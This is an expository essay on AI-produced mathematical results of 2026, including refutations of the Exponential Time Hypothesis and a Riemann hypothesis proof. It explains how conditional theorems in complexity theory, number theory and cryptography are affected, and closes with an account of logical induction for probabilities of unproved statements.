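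About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean. People have to check the others by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day, none of which had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

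OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, the 4,000 problems together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Some famous problems took more computation. OpenAI's model worked for about 88 hours on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours on formalizing and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its attempts at the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize each.

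The success rate is hard to compare with earlier ones. In August OpenAI had published solutions to ten major problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000, but does not give the number of failures. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success. A rumour passed on by theHigherGeometer (2026) put the number of attempts at about 500, which would be a success rate of 2 per cent. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45 per cent for another of OpenAI's announcements. The gap between these rates probably reflects the company's choice of problems at least as much as the model's ability.

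### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is harder to attribute to a lucky choice of problem. Mowshowitz observes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that one could earlier ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test more often than any other problem.

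The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks, with Alpöge choosing the directions and Claude proposing and developing arguments. Alpöge does not yet understand all of the arguments. Several independent programs checked the result within about a day, so here too, finding a proof took much longer than checking it.

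Blind enumeration could not have found this proof. If its 17 million lines average 40 characters, it has nearly 700 million characters, and the number of possible strings of that length has about a billion digits. It is also probably not the shortest proof. A formal proof is usually much longer than the same argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and the ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively.

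### What the successes are evidence of

These results do not show that P = NP, and no list of solved problems could. A program that stored the 372 results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could print any of them immediately but would not help with the next problem. P versus NP concerns how one method's running time grows over all formulas and lengths. To show that P = NP, someone would have to give a method and prove that it is fast on every input.

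Worst-case hardness does not rule out the successes either. If P ≠ NP, every method is too slow on infinitely many inputs, but the open problems that mathematicians care about may not be among them. Mathematicians choose problems that connect with what they already know, and the proofs often connect with that knowledge too. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating describes OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis as combining many things that people had toyed with but not put together. A model that has learned from most of the mathematical literature is well placed to find such combinations. Keating's first impression of the full proof was that it was completely different, so recombining familiar ideas may not explain every success.

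Breaking ciphers is a better candidate for a problem that stays hard. Cipher designers try to make a nearly correct key look no more promising than any other wrong key. If they succeed, a program that learns to guide the search gets no help from its wrong guesses in getting closer to the right key. Even P ≠ NP is not known to imply that secure ciphers exist, because it guarantees only that some inputs are hard, while a cipher must be hard to break for almost every key.

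For a bounded reasoner, how long a problem has stayed open is weak evidence of how hard its proof is to find. Many of the problems in the October release had gone unsolved for decades, and the model typically needed hours. Sometimes just knowing that a solution exists is enough to redirect the search. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other AI models proved one of the ten August results, the existence of non-sofic groups, in ordinary chat sessions after OpenAI had announced it.

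The failures are much harder to interpret. A "no" from Gödel's machine would establish that no proof of the chosen length exists. When an AI model fails, the statement may be false or have no proof in the usual systems, its shortest proof may be too long, or the model may have missed a short one. This uncertainty applies to roughly 3,600 of OpenAI's problems, perhaps somewhat fewer, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published only the results it judged significant enough.

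Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed on. Others could then see whether the failures cluster in particular fields and try the same problems with more computation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that makes failures visible from the start. It uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026 and already stated in Lean. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Even there, an unsolved problem shows only that one system did not find an answer within that budget.

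## Theorems that rest on unproved conjectures

Mathematicians who cannot prove a statement H can still work out what follows from it. The result is a conditional theorem, a proved statement of the form "if H holds, then C". Its proof can be as rigorous as any other, but the theorem gives no reason to believe C without some reason to believe H.

Complexity theorists depend on conditional theorems because they can prove so little outright about how long solving a problem must take. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, defends making assumptions about such questions, arguing that too much scepticism can harm science and that discarding all evidence short of proof would not help find the truth sooner. In October 2026, several of the field's most widely used assumptions turned out to be false within a few weeks.

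### Two conjectures about satisfiability

Solving 3-SAT by trying every combination of values for its n variables takes about 2^n steps. The best methods known before October 2026 took about 1.31^n steps, or roughly 2^(0.39n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured a limit to such improvements, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant c greater than 0, no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps.

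The strong form, SETH, implies ETH. It concerns k-SAT, where each condition offers at most k alternatives, and states that for every ε greater than 0 there is some k for which k-SAT takes at least 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, allowing longer conditions eventually removes almost all of the advantage any algorithm has over trying every combination.

SETH also implies limits on problems in P. In the Orthogonal Vectors problem, we have two lists of N vectors of 0s and 1s and want one vector from each list such that no position has a 1 in both. Checking every pair takes about N^2 comparisons. Ryan Williams found a way to translate satisfiability into this problem. His translation splits the n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) combinations of values. Each combination becomes a vector with one position per condition, which holds 0 if the combination meets the condition and 1 if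 it does not. A pair of vectors with no 1 in the same position then gives a choice of values that meets every condition. Since N is 2^(n/2), a method for Orthogonal Vectors that took about N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k, and SETH would be false.

In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk used a similar translation for edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. The textbook method takes about N^2 steps for texts of N letters. They showed that if SETH holds, no method can compute edit distance in N^1.9 steps, or in N to any other fixed power below 2.

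### A reduction from 3-SAT to planar graphs

Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. A typical use of ETH concerns Hamiltonian cycles in planar graphs. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once, and a graph is planar if it can be drawn without crossing edges.

The size s of a 3-SAT problem is its number of variables plus its number of conditions. The problem can be drawn with a point for each variable and each condition, and a line from each condition to each variable it mentions. The drawing has at most 3s lines, which cross at most about 4.5s^2 times. Replacing each crossing with a small planar network that carries both values across makes the drawing planar. Further small networks turn it into a graph that has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. This graph has N vertices, where N is at most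 a constant times s^2.

A method that found Hamiltonian cycles in planar graphs in 2^(N^0.4) steps would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(s^0.8) steps, because N is about s^2. More generally, a running time of 2^o(√N) for planar graphs would give 2^o(s) for 3-SAT, where o(√N) is any quantity that becomes negligible compared with √N as N grows.

This does not yet contradict ETH, because ETH bounds the running time in terms of the number of variables, n, and a 3-SAT problem can have far more conditions than variables. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane removed this obstacle with their sparsification lemma. For any η greater than 0, it splits a 3-SAT problem into at most 2^(ηn) problems on the same variables, each with at most a constant times n conditions. The original problem has a solution exactly when at least one of the new ones does. If we choose η well below ETH's constant c, we can solve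 all the new problems fast enough to contradict ETH.

ETH therefore implies that no method finds Hamiltonian cycles in planar graphs in 2^o(√N) steps. Known methods take 2^O(√N) steps, where O(√N) means at most a constant times √N, so the conditional theorem seemed to explain why nobody had found a much faster method.

### The refutation

OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026. Anthropic followed within hours, and both companies dated their models' discovery to 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked its proof in Lean the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the written paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu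 exponenciálního času* notes that it still refutes ETH.

For every fixed k, the new algorithms count the solutions of a k-SAT problem with n variables in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The factor log log n / √log n tends to 0, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive constant c. This refutes ETH, and because it holds for every fixed k, it also refutes SETH. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when n is 2^100 and about 0.13 when n is 2^10,000, before we multiply by the constant hidden in the O notation.

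Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the saving comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns counting into a large sum over a network of K nodes in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. It rewrites the requirement that each pair agree on its shared bits as a signed sum of terms, each of which takes less computation. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the merged network. Each further level squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent per shared bit by about √2. Squaring K only doubles log K, so the total saving grows like √log K.

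Williams doubted these conjectures years before the refutation, when he said in the talk *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that he believed SETH was false and that most of his colleagues disagreed. He joked that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime, since a proof of SETH would also show that P ≠ NP. His attempts to refute SETH failed, but they led him to a faster method for finding shortest paths and to a well-known theorem about circuits. He was also less sure than most that P ≠ NP. He put the chance that P = NP at 20 per cent, while the blog Computational Complexity (2018) put it close to zero.

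Williams told AFP that he felt vindicated because he had not fully believed ETH either (The Standard, 2026). Paturi said he was surprised. Experts had therefore disagreed about ETH even while hundreds of papers assumed it.

### What happened to the conclusions

Anthropic estimated that more than 800 published papers had assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Daniel Lokshtanov, who works on graph algorithms, thought its refutation might make about 50 of his own papers irrelevant or in need of review, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

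The proofs in these papers are all still valid. Every theorem of the form "if ETH holds, then C" is still true, though now trivially, because a conditional with a false premise is true whatever C is. The reduction behind each theorem still gives a procedure for turning a fast method for one problem into a fast method for 3-SAT. But ETH is no longer a reason to think that the first problem has no fast method.

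Some of the conclusions are now known to be false. ETH implied that no algorithm could decide in 2^o(n) steps whether a graph with n vertices can be coloured with three colours so that neighbours always differ. Two true/false variables can encode each vertex's colour, and each edge then requires conditions on only four variables. The problem is therefore a case of 4-SAT with 2n variables, which the new algorithms solve in 2^o(n) steps. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, ETH and SETH have many consequences whether they are true or false, and faster colouring is one consequence of their being false.

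Other conclusions may still be true. A reduction from 3-SAT to a planar graph problem does not turn a faster method for 3-SAT into a faster method for the planar graph problem. That would require a reduction from the planar graph problem to 3-SAT that uses very few variables. Describing a Hamiltonian cycle takes at least about N variables in any obvious encoding, so the new algorithms are much slower on this problem than the existing 2^O(√N) methods. Chukhin makes the same point about Orthogonal Vectors, where the conjecture that about N^2 steps are necessary remains open.

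Problems that require a connected solution are also difficult, because the natural encodings of connectedness add too many variables. One example is finding a connected set of vertices that touches every edge. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) still gives only an exponential method for this problem, which takes O(1.6444^n) time.

The lower bound on the time needed to compute edit distance also still has a possible foundation. The reductions for Orthogonal Vectors and edit distance work for conditions of any length, but the new algorithms work only when the length has a fixed limit. Theorists can therefore replace SETH with the still unrefuted conjecture that satisfiability takes nearly 2^n steps when conditions can be any length.

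### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker conjecture than ETH. Their Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) states that, for every ε > 0, no method solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. SH rules out an exponent such as L^0.99 but allows L/log L. The algorithms of October 2026 do not come close to refuting it. When n is 2^10,000, their exponent is at most about 8 times smaller than n, ignoring the hidden constant, while n^0.99 is 2^100 times smaller.

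In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), publishing as the MIT Hardness Group, propose SH as the new premise. They first prove that SH is equivalent to the corresponding statement about 3-SAT with n variables. Their proof uses a version of the sparsification lemma in which η shrinks as n grows. This version splits a problem into about 2^(n^(1−δ)) new problems with at most about n^(1+Cδ) conditions each, for some constant C. If a method saved a fixed power of the size on each new problem, a small enough δ would preserve some of that saving in the total.

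They then show how to reuse the old reductions. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT problem of size s into a problem of size N, where N is about s^b, then SH rules out a running time of 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) for every ε > 0. For Hamiltonian cycles in planar graphs, b is 2. A method that took 2^(N^0.4) steps would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.8) steps, so SH rules it out, as ETH did. A method that took 2^(√N/log N) steps would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s/(2 log s)) steps, which contradicts ETH but not SH.

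The table lists some of the bounds that Brunner and colleagues compare. Each entry is a running time that the hypothesis rules out, ignoring factors polynomial in the input length.

| Problem | Size after the reduction | Ruled out by ETH | Ruled out by SH, for every ε > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | s | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
| Colouring n vertices with three colours | s | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
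| Hamiltonian cycle in a planar graph with n vertices | s^2 | 2^o(√n) | 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Placing guards who can see all of a terrain with n vertices | s^3 | 2^o(n^(1/3)) | 2^O(n^(1/3−ε)) |
| Shortest tour of n points in three-dimensional space | s^(3/2) | 2^o(n^(2/3)) | 2^O(n^(2/3−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | s/log s | 2^o(k log k) | 2^O(k^(1−ε)) |

The last row shows the largest loss. In k × k Clique, the vertices form a grid with k rows and k columns, and the task is to choose one vertex from each row so that every two chosen vertices share an edge. Trying all k^k choices takes about 2^(k log k) steps, and ETH implied that this was essentially the best possible. SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes only 2^k steps. For k = 1,000, the two exponents are about 10,000 and 1,000. SH cannot recover such bounds because it concerns only fixed powers, and the logarithm grows more slowly than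 any fixed positive power of k.

One response is to adopt the lost bound itself as a premise. Stefan Szeider has hypothesized that no algorithm solves k × k Clique in 2^o(k log k) time, and has used this to recover several other bounds. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts instead from the standard conjecture FPT ≠ W[1]. It states that no algorithm can find k vertices that are all joined to each other in an n-vertex graph in F(k) × n^c steps, where F is a computable function and c is the same for every k. ETH implies this conjecture, but the conjecture may hold even though ETH does not, because a false statement can have true consequences.

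Molter's reductions encode the choice of vertices so compactly that some measure p of the new problem is at most g(k) log n, for a computable function g. Suppose a method solved the new problem in 2^(p/j) steps for any chosen j, once p was large enough. Taking j = g(k) would make the exponent at most log n and the number of steps at most n, contradicting the conjecture. This argument recovers several bounds that SH loses, including one with an exponent of t log t for colouring graphs of treewidth t, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. It rules out only methods for which one can compute how large p must be for each j.

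Brunner and colleagues discuss what to assume if SH fails too. One could conjecture that the exponent must be at least some smaller fixed power of L or, if that fails, that satisfiability needs more than 2^((log L)^c) steps for every constant c. Each conjecture is safer than the one before it but supports weaker conclusions.

### When the new algorithms would be faster

Even where a conjecture is false, the faster method may help only on inputs too large to write down. Majdoddin calculated the input size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods for counting solutions. For 3-SAT problems with one condition per variable, the original version needed about 2^33,858 conditions. Four days after the announcement, Majdoddin had improved the algorithm and cut this to about 2^420 (3×10^126), still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

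Problems with one condition per variable are also unusually favourable. With 4.26 conditions per variable, near the point where random 3-SAT problems are hardest, the improved algorithm becomes faster than even a search through every combination only at about 2^10,766 conditions. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that this happens at about 2^(8.6×10^9) variables, a number with some 2.6 billion digits. These figures come from the main term of the time bound, so the true sizes may be larger. OpenAI's algorithm overtakes the earlier methods only at still larger sizes.

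A practical algorithm would need a different idea, not just better constants. Majdoddin proves that a broad class of algorithms, including Anthropic's, offers no advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone, though improvements often follow a first breakthrough.

ETH requires only that some positive constant c exist, and if c is small enough, even exponential time is short on inputs of ordinary size. An engineer can't use ETH or a refutation of it to determine whether a particular problem with 300 variables is hard.

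The 3SUM conjecture failed in a similar way earlier that month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given integers add to zero. A simple method takes about n^2 steps, and the conjecture was that no method saves a fixed power of n. Chukhin reports that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found a method that takes O(n^1.9992) steps when the integers are at most polynomially large. If we ignore constant factors, this saves less than 2 per cent of the steps for a billion integers, and it halves them only when n reaches 2^1,250. Others soon found faster algorithms.

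Many conditional theorems in geometry relied on the 3SUM conjecture. To check whether a list contains three different numbers that add up to zero, one can plot each number x as the point (x, x^3). The points for three different numbers a, b and c lie on a line exactly when a + b + c = 0. A much faster way to check whether any three points in a set lie on a line would therefore have refuted the conjecture. The conjecture has since been refuted, but this reduction only turns numbers into points, so the refutation does not provide a faster test for arbitrary points.

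### Theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was also a premise of many theorems, and it turned out to be true. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had widely assumed it for decades. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis holds, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, by less than √x ln x/(8π) for every x of at least 2,657. There are about 4.4×10^97 primes up to 10^100, and Schoenfeld's theorem puts the error of the estimate below 10^51.

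Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis that Schoenfeld's bound assumes, so the bound is now unconditional by modus ponens. This works only if their proof does not depend on another conjecture, and Techno-Science reports that the Lean checkers confirmed that it relies on no additional unproven assumptions. A complete proof of Schoenfeld's bound now includes those 17 million lines, unless someone finds a shorter route.

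Many other theorems need a stronger premise, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original claim to all Dirichlet L-functions. In 1976 Gary Miller described a method that decides in polynomial time whether a number is prime, provided that this hypothesis holds. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time method that needs no such premise, but it is slower. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's argument also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which would mean that Miller's method no longer needs the condition.

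Christopher Hooley's 1967 theorem is still conditional. It assumes the Riemann hypothesis for functions associated with larger number systems, often called the extended Riemann hypothesis. The theorem implies, for example, that the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits for infinitely many primes p, as it does for 1/7 = 0.142857142857.... Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as expecting to prove the extended hypothesis too, with more time.

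Mathematicians can sometimes remove an unproved premise from a theorem by showing that the theorem also follows if the premise is false. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that the class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails, grows without limit in one family of number systems. Erich Hecke proved this on the assumption that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn proved it on the assumption that the hypothesis is false. Together, the two proofs established Gauss's conjecture, although mathematicians still do not know whether the hypothesis is true.

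### Security proofs in cryptography

People who use encryption depend on conditional theorems. Most security proofs show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard. Michael Rabin gave an early example in 1979. His scheme encrypts a number x as the remainder of x^2 after division by N, where N is the product of two large secret primes.

If a program could find a square root of any such remainder, we could factor N by choosing a random number r and giving the program the remainder of r^2. Apart from rare exceptions, this remainder has four square roots, and the program's input doesn't depend on which of them we chose as r. Half the time, therefore, it returns a root s other than r and N − r, and the greatest common divisor of N and s − r is one of the secret primes. For example, let N = 77 and r = 5, so that the remainder is 25. Another square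 root of 25 is 16, because 16^2 = 256 = 3 × 77 + 25, and 16 − 5 = 11 is a factor of 77.

Breaking Rabin's scheme in this way is therefore about as hard as factoring, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The fastest known factoring method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, runs in subexponential time. Engineers allow for this by using larger numbers, commonly of at least 2,048 bits. The premise that matters to them is that nobody can factor numbers of that size with existing computers. The refutation of ETH does not affect this premise, and Impagliazzo told AFP that the result is not a security threat, though future extensions might require stronger encryption.

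Some cryptographic premises have failed at sizes that people intended to use. The security of SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, depended on the difficulty of a problem about maps between elliptic curves. In July 2022, shortly after SIKE had reached the fourth round of the US government's selection process for new standards, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a fast solution, which recovered a key of the smallest proposed size in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack showed that the premise of the security proof was false, without finding a mistake in its deductions, so the proof no longer gave anyone a reason to use the scheme.

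For some ciphers, no proof reduces their security to the difficulty of a simpler problem. People trust AES, one of the most widely used ciphers, mainly because years of attempts to break it have failed. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* describes two attacks that the company developed with its model Claude Mythos, one on the signature scheme HAWK and an improved one on a version of AES with fewer rounds. Neither breaks the full AES. But if AI makes serious attacks easy to carry out, a cipher that survives many of them will have stronger evidence for its security than one that only people have tried to break.

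## Giving probabilities to statements nobody has proved

An estimate like Ryan Williams's 20 per cent probability for P = NP is useful to anyone who has to act before there is a proof, for instance by choosing a cipher or deciding which conjecture to work on. But if P ≠ NP has a proof, the standard rules of probability require P = NP to have probability 0, even if nobody ever finds the proof.

Williams was expressing logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but the reasoner has not worked out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, contrast it with ordinary uncertainty by imagining a computer whose program we know. If we are unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, we have to look at the coin. If we are unsure because the program calculates a distant digit of π, we can find the output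 by doing the calculation, without observing anything.

### Why probability theory assumes logical omniscience

Let A be the statement that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7. Computers have calculated hundreds of trillions of digits, but no known method could compute this one. There are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them, so a probability of 10 per cent for A seems right.

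Probability theory does not allow A to have a probability of 10 per cent. If X implies Y, Y must be at least as probable as X. If the digit is 7, A is a theorem, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A must therefore be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the digit is not 7, the same argument gives the negation of A probability 1 and A itself probability 0. A reasoner that obeys the rules of probability must therefore already know every logical consequence of what it believes, an idealisation called logical omniscience.

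The best-known defence of the rules of probability treats probabilities as betting prices. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, would spend $1.20 on a pair that is always worth $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner must obey the rules of probability to be safe from Dutch books. But in this argument a loss is certain if it occurs in every logically possible case, and the digits of π are the same in all of them. If a particular digit is 7, selling a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if it is 7 guarantees a loss of 90 cents, even if nobody has computed the digit. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is too strict, since a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner does not.

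Giving A a probability of 10 per cent and keeping the rest of logic unchanged also causes problems. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of a bet on whether the 10^100th digit is odd. One of the two answers is false, and a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. A bettor who gives each answer a probability of one half could conclude that the bet is worth at least $500 million. To avoid this, a reasoner must be able to consider a false answer without drawing every conclusion that follows from it.

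Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, faces the same difficulty, because its standard models have agents who know all the consequences of what they know. Solaki's *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (2021) represents each inference as a separate step that uses some of an agent's limited resources, so the agent reaches only the conclusions those resources allow. Her models describe what a limited reasoner has worked out so far, but they do not give probabilities to the statements it has not settled.

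### Hacking, Garber and Gaifman

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as a person knows. On his view, someone can know X and "if X then Y" without having combined them, and so without knowing Y. The person's probabilities have to respect an implication only once the person has noticed it. This allows a probability of 10 per cent for A, but it also allows almost any other number. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the rule until someone proves the implication leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

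Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal concerned a puzzle about scientific evidence that Clark Glymour had raised. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein derived the extra shift from general relativity, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. Under the standard rules of probability, the derivation could not have added any support, because the observation was already known and the implication, as a logical truth, already had probability 1.

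Garber added sentences of the form "T implies E" to the reasoner's language and treated them as units with no internal structure, so that they could have probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose a physicist gives theory T a probability of 10 per cent. E is the known shift, and the physicist gives "T implies E" a probability of 50 per cent if T is true and 10 per cent if T is false. After deriving E from T, the physicist should raise the probability of T to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or about 36 per cent. But the physicist chose these numbers, and Garber's rules do not guarantee that such a discovery raises the probability of T. Garber's reasoner must also still recognise every tautology, and a fast method for doing that would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

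Haim Gaifman helped found the study of probabilities for logical sentences in 1964, with an account that assumes logical omniscience. In 2004 he proposed limiting the sentences a reasoner considers. The reasoner chooses a finite set of sentences that bear on its question, and its probabilities have to respect only the deductions that stay inside this set. A theorem can have a probability below 1 if all its proofs go outside the set. However, a statement's probability then depends on the chosen set, and adding sentences can force the reasoner to revise it.

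All three proposals allow an unproved statement to have a probability, but none says how to calculate it. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) quotes an exchange about this problem. Gödel gave as an example the statement that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n^2th is not 0. He thought its probability approaches 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos asked at which n the probability would pass 0.999.

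### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept the idea of betting but limited the bookmaker's computing power. Their theory, logical induction, describes a market in which every sentence of a formal language has a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 per cent.

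The market runs for infinitely many days while a slow deductive process lists theorems. By day n, for example, the process might have listed every theorem that PA can prove in at most n characters. The market's prices are supposed to predict which theorems it will list later.

A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares. On day n, the program must run in time polynomial in n. The strategy can depend on all prices up to that day, but it must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in the trade. For instance, a trader may not buy a whole share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell a whole share otherwise.

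A trader's wealth is its cash plus the value of its shares. We calculate it separately for each plausible case, meaning each assignment of true and false to the sentences that fits the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if its wealth, across all days and plausible cases, never falls below some fixed limit but has no upper limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

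Suppose the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader can buy one share a day. Until the deductive process lists 1 + 1 = 2, it is still plausible that the statement is false, so the trader may appear to lose 50 cents a day. After that, every share is worth $1 in all plausible cases, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. A logical inductor therefore cannot leave the price at 50 cents.

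Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose PA proves "X or Y" but neither X nor Y. A trader buys ten shares in X at 20 cents and ten in Y at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "X or Y", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible case.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm uses a list of all polynomial-time traders. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. A program that has not produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n the algorithm uses only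 the first n entries.

The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy trades normally until a trade could lose it more than its budget in some plausible case. The algorithm shrinks that trade to fit the budget and stops the copy once its budget is gone.

Next, it combines all the copies into one trader, multiplying the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the combined loss of all the copies to $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too. The combined trader would then also exploit the market, since the other copies could reduce its gains by at most $2.

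Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. Such prices can be found with a rule that raises the price of each sentence the combined trader buys and lowers the price of each one it sells, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain, whichever sentences are true. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the combined trader gains at most $2^(−n) on day n. Its total gain then stays below $1, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

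### An example with two related sentences

Let B be the statement that the 10^100th digit of π is odd. A implies B, because 7 is odd. Suppose the deductive process has already listed "if A then B", and that the market has only two traders:

- The implication trader acts when A costs more than B. It sells a number of A shares equal to the price difference in dollars and buys the same number of B shares.
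- The 60/40 trader treats A as worth 60 cents and B as worth 40. It buys or sells a number of shares in each equal to the difference between its own value and the price.

As numbers 1 and 2 on the list, their copies have total weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Let a and b be the prices of A and B in dollars. The combined trades cancel when

(0.6 − a)/4 = (a − b)/2 and (b − 0.4)/4 = (a − b)/2.

The solution is a = 0.52 and b = 0.48. At these prices the implication trader sells 0.04 shares in A and buys 0.04 in B, while the 60/40 trader buys 0.08 in A and sells 0.08 in B. The table shows what each gains or loses per day before weighting.

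| Plausible case | Implication trader | 60/40 trader |
|---|---|---|
| The digit is 7 | +0.16 cents | −0.32 cents |
| The digit is odd but not 7 | +4.16 cents | −8.32 cents |
| The digit is even | +0.16 cents | −0.32 cents |

With these weights, the gains and losses cancel in every row, so the combined trader makes nothing. But A still costs 4 cents more than B, although it cannot be more probable. The budgets shrink this difference over time. After about twelve days, the 60/40 trader would have lost nearly $1 if the digit is odd but not 7, so its copy with a $1 budget stops. That copy had half of the trader's total weight, and without it the difference falls to 2.2 cents. It falls to 1.2 cents when the copy with a $2 budget stops, and continues towards 0.

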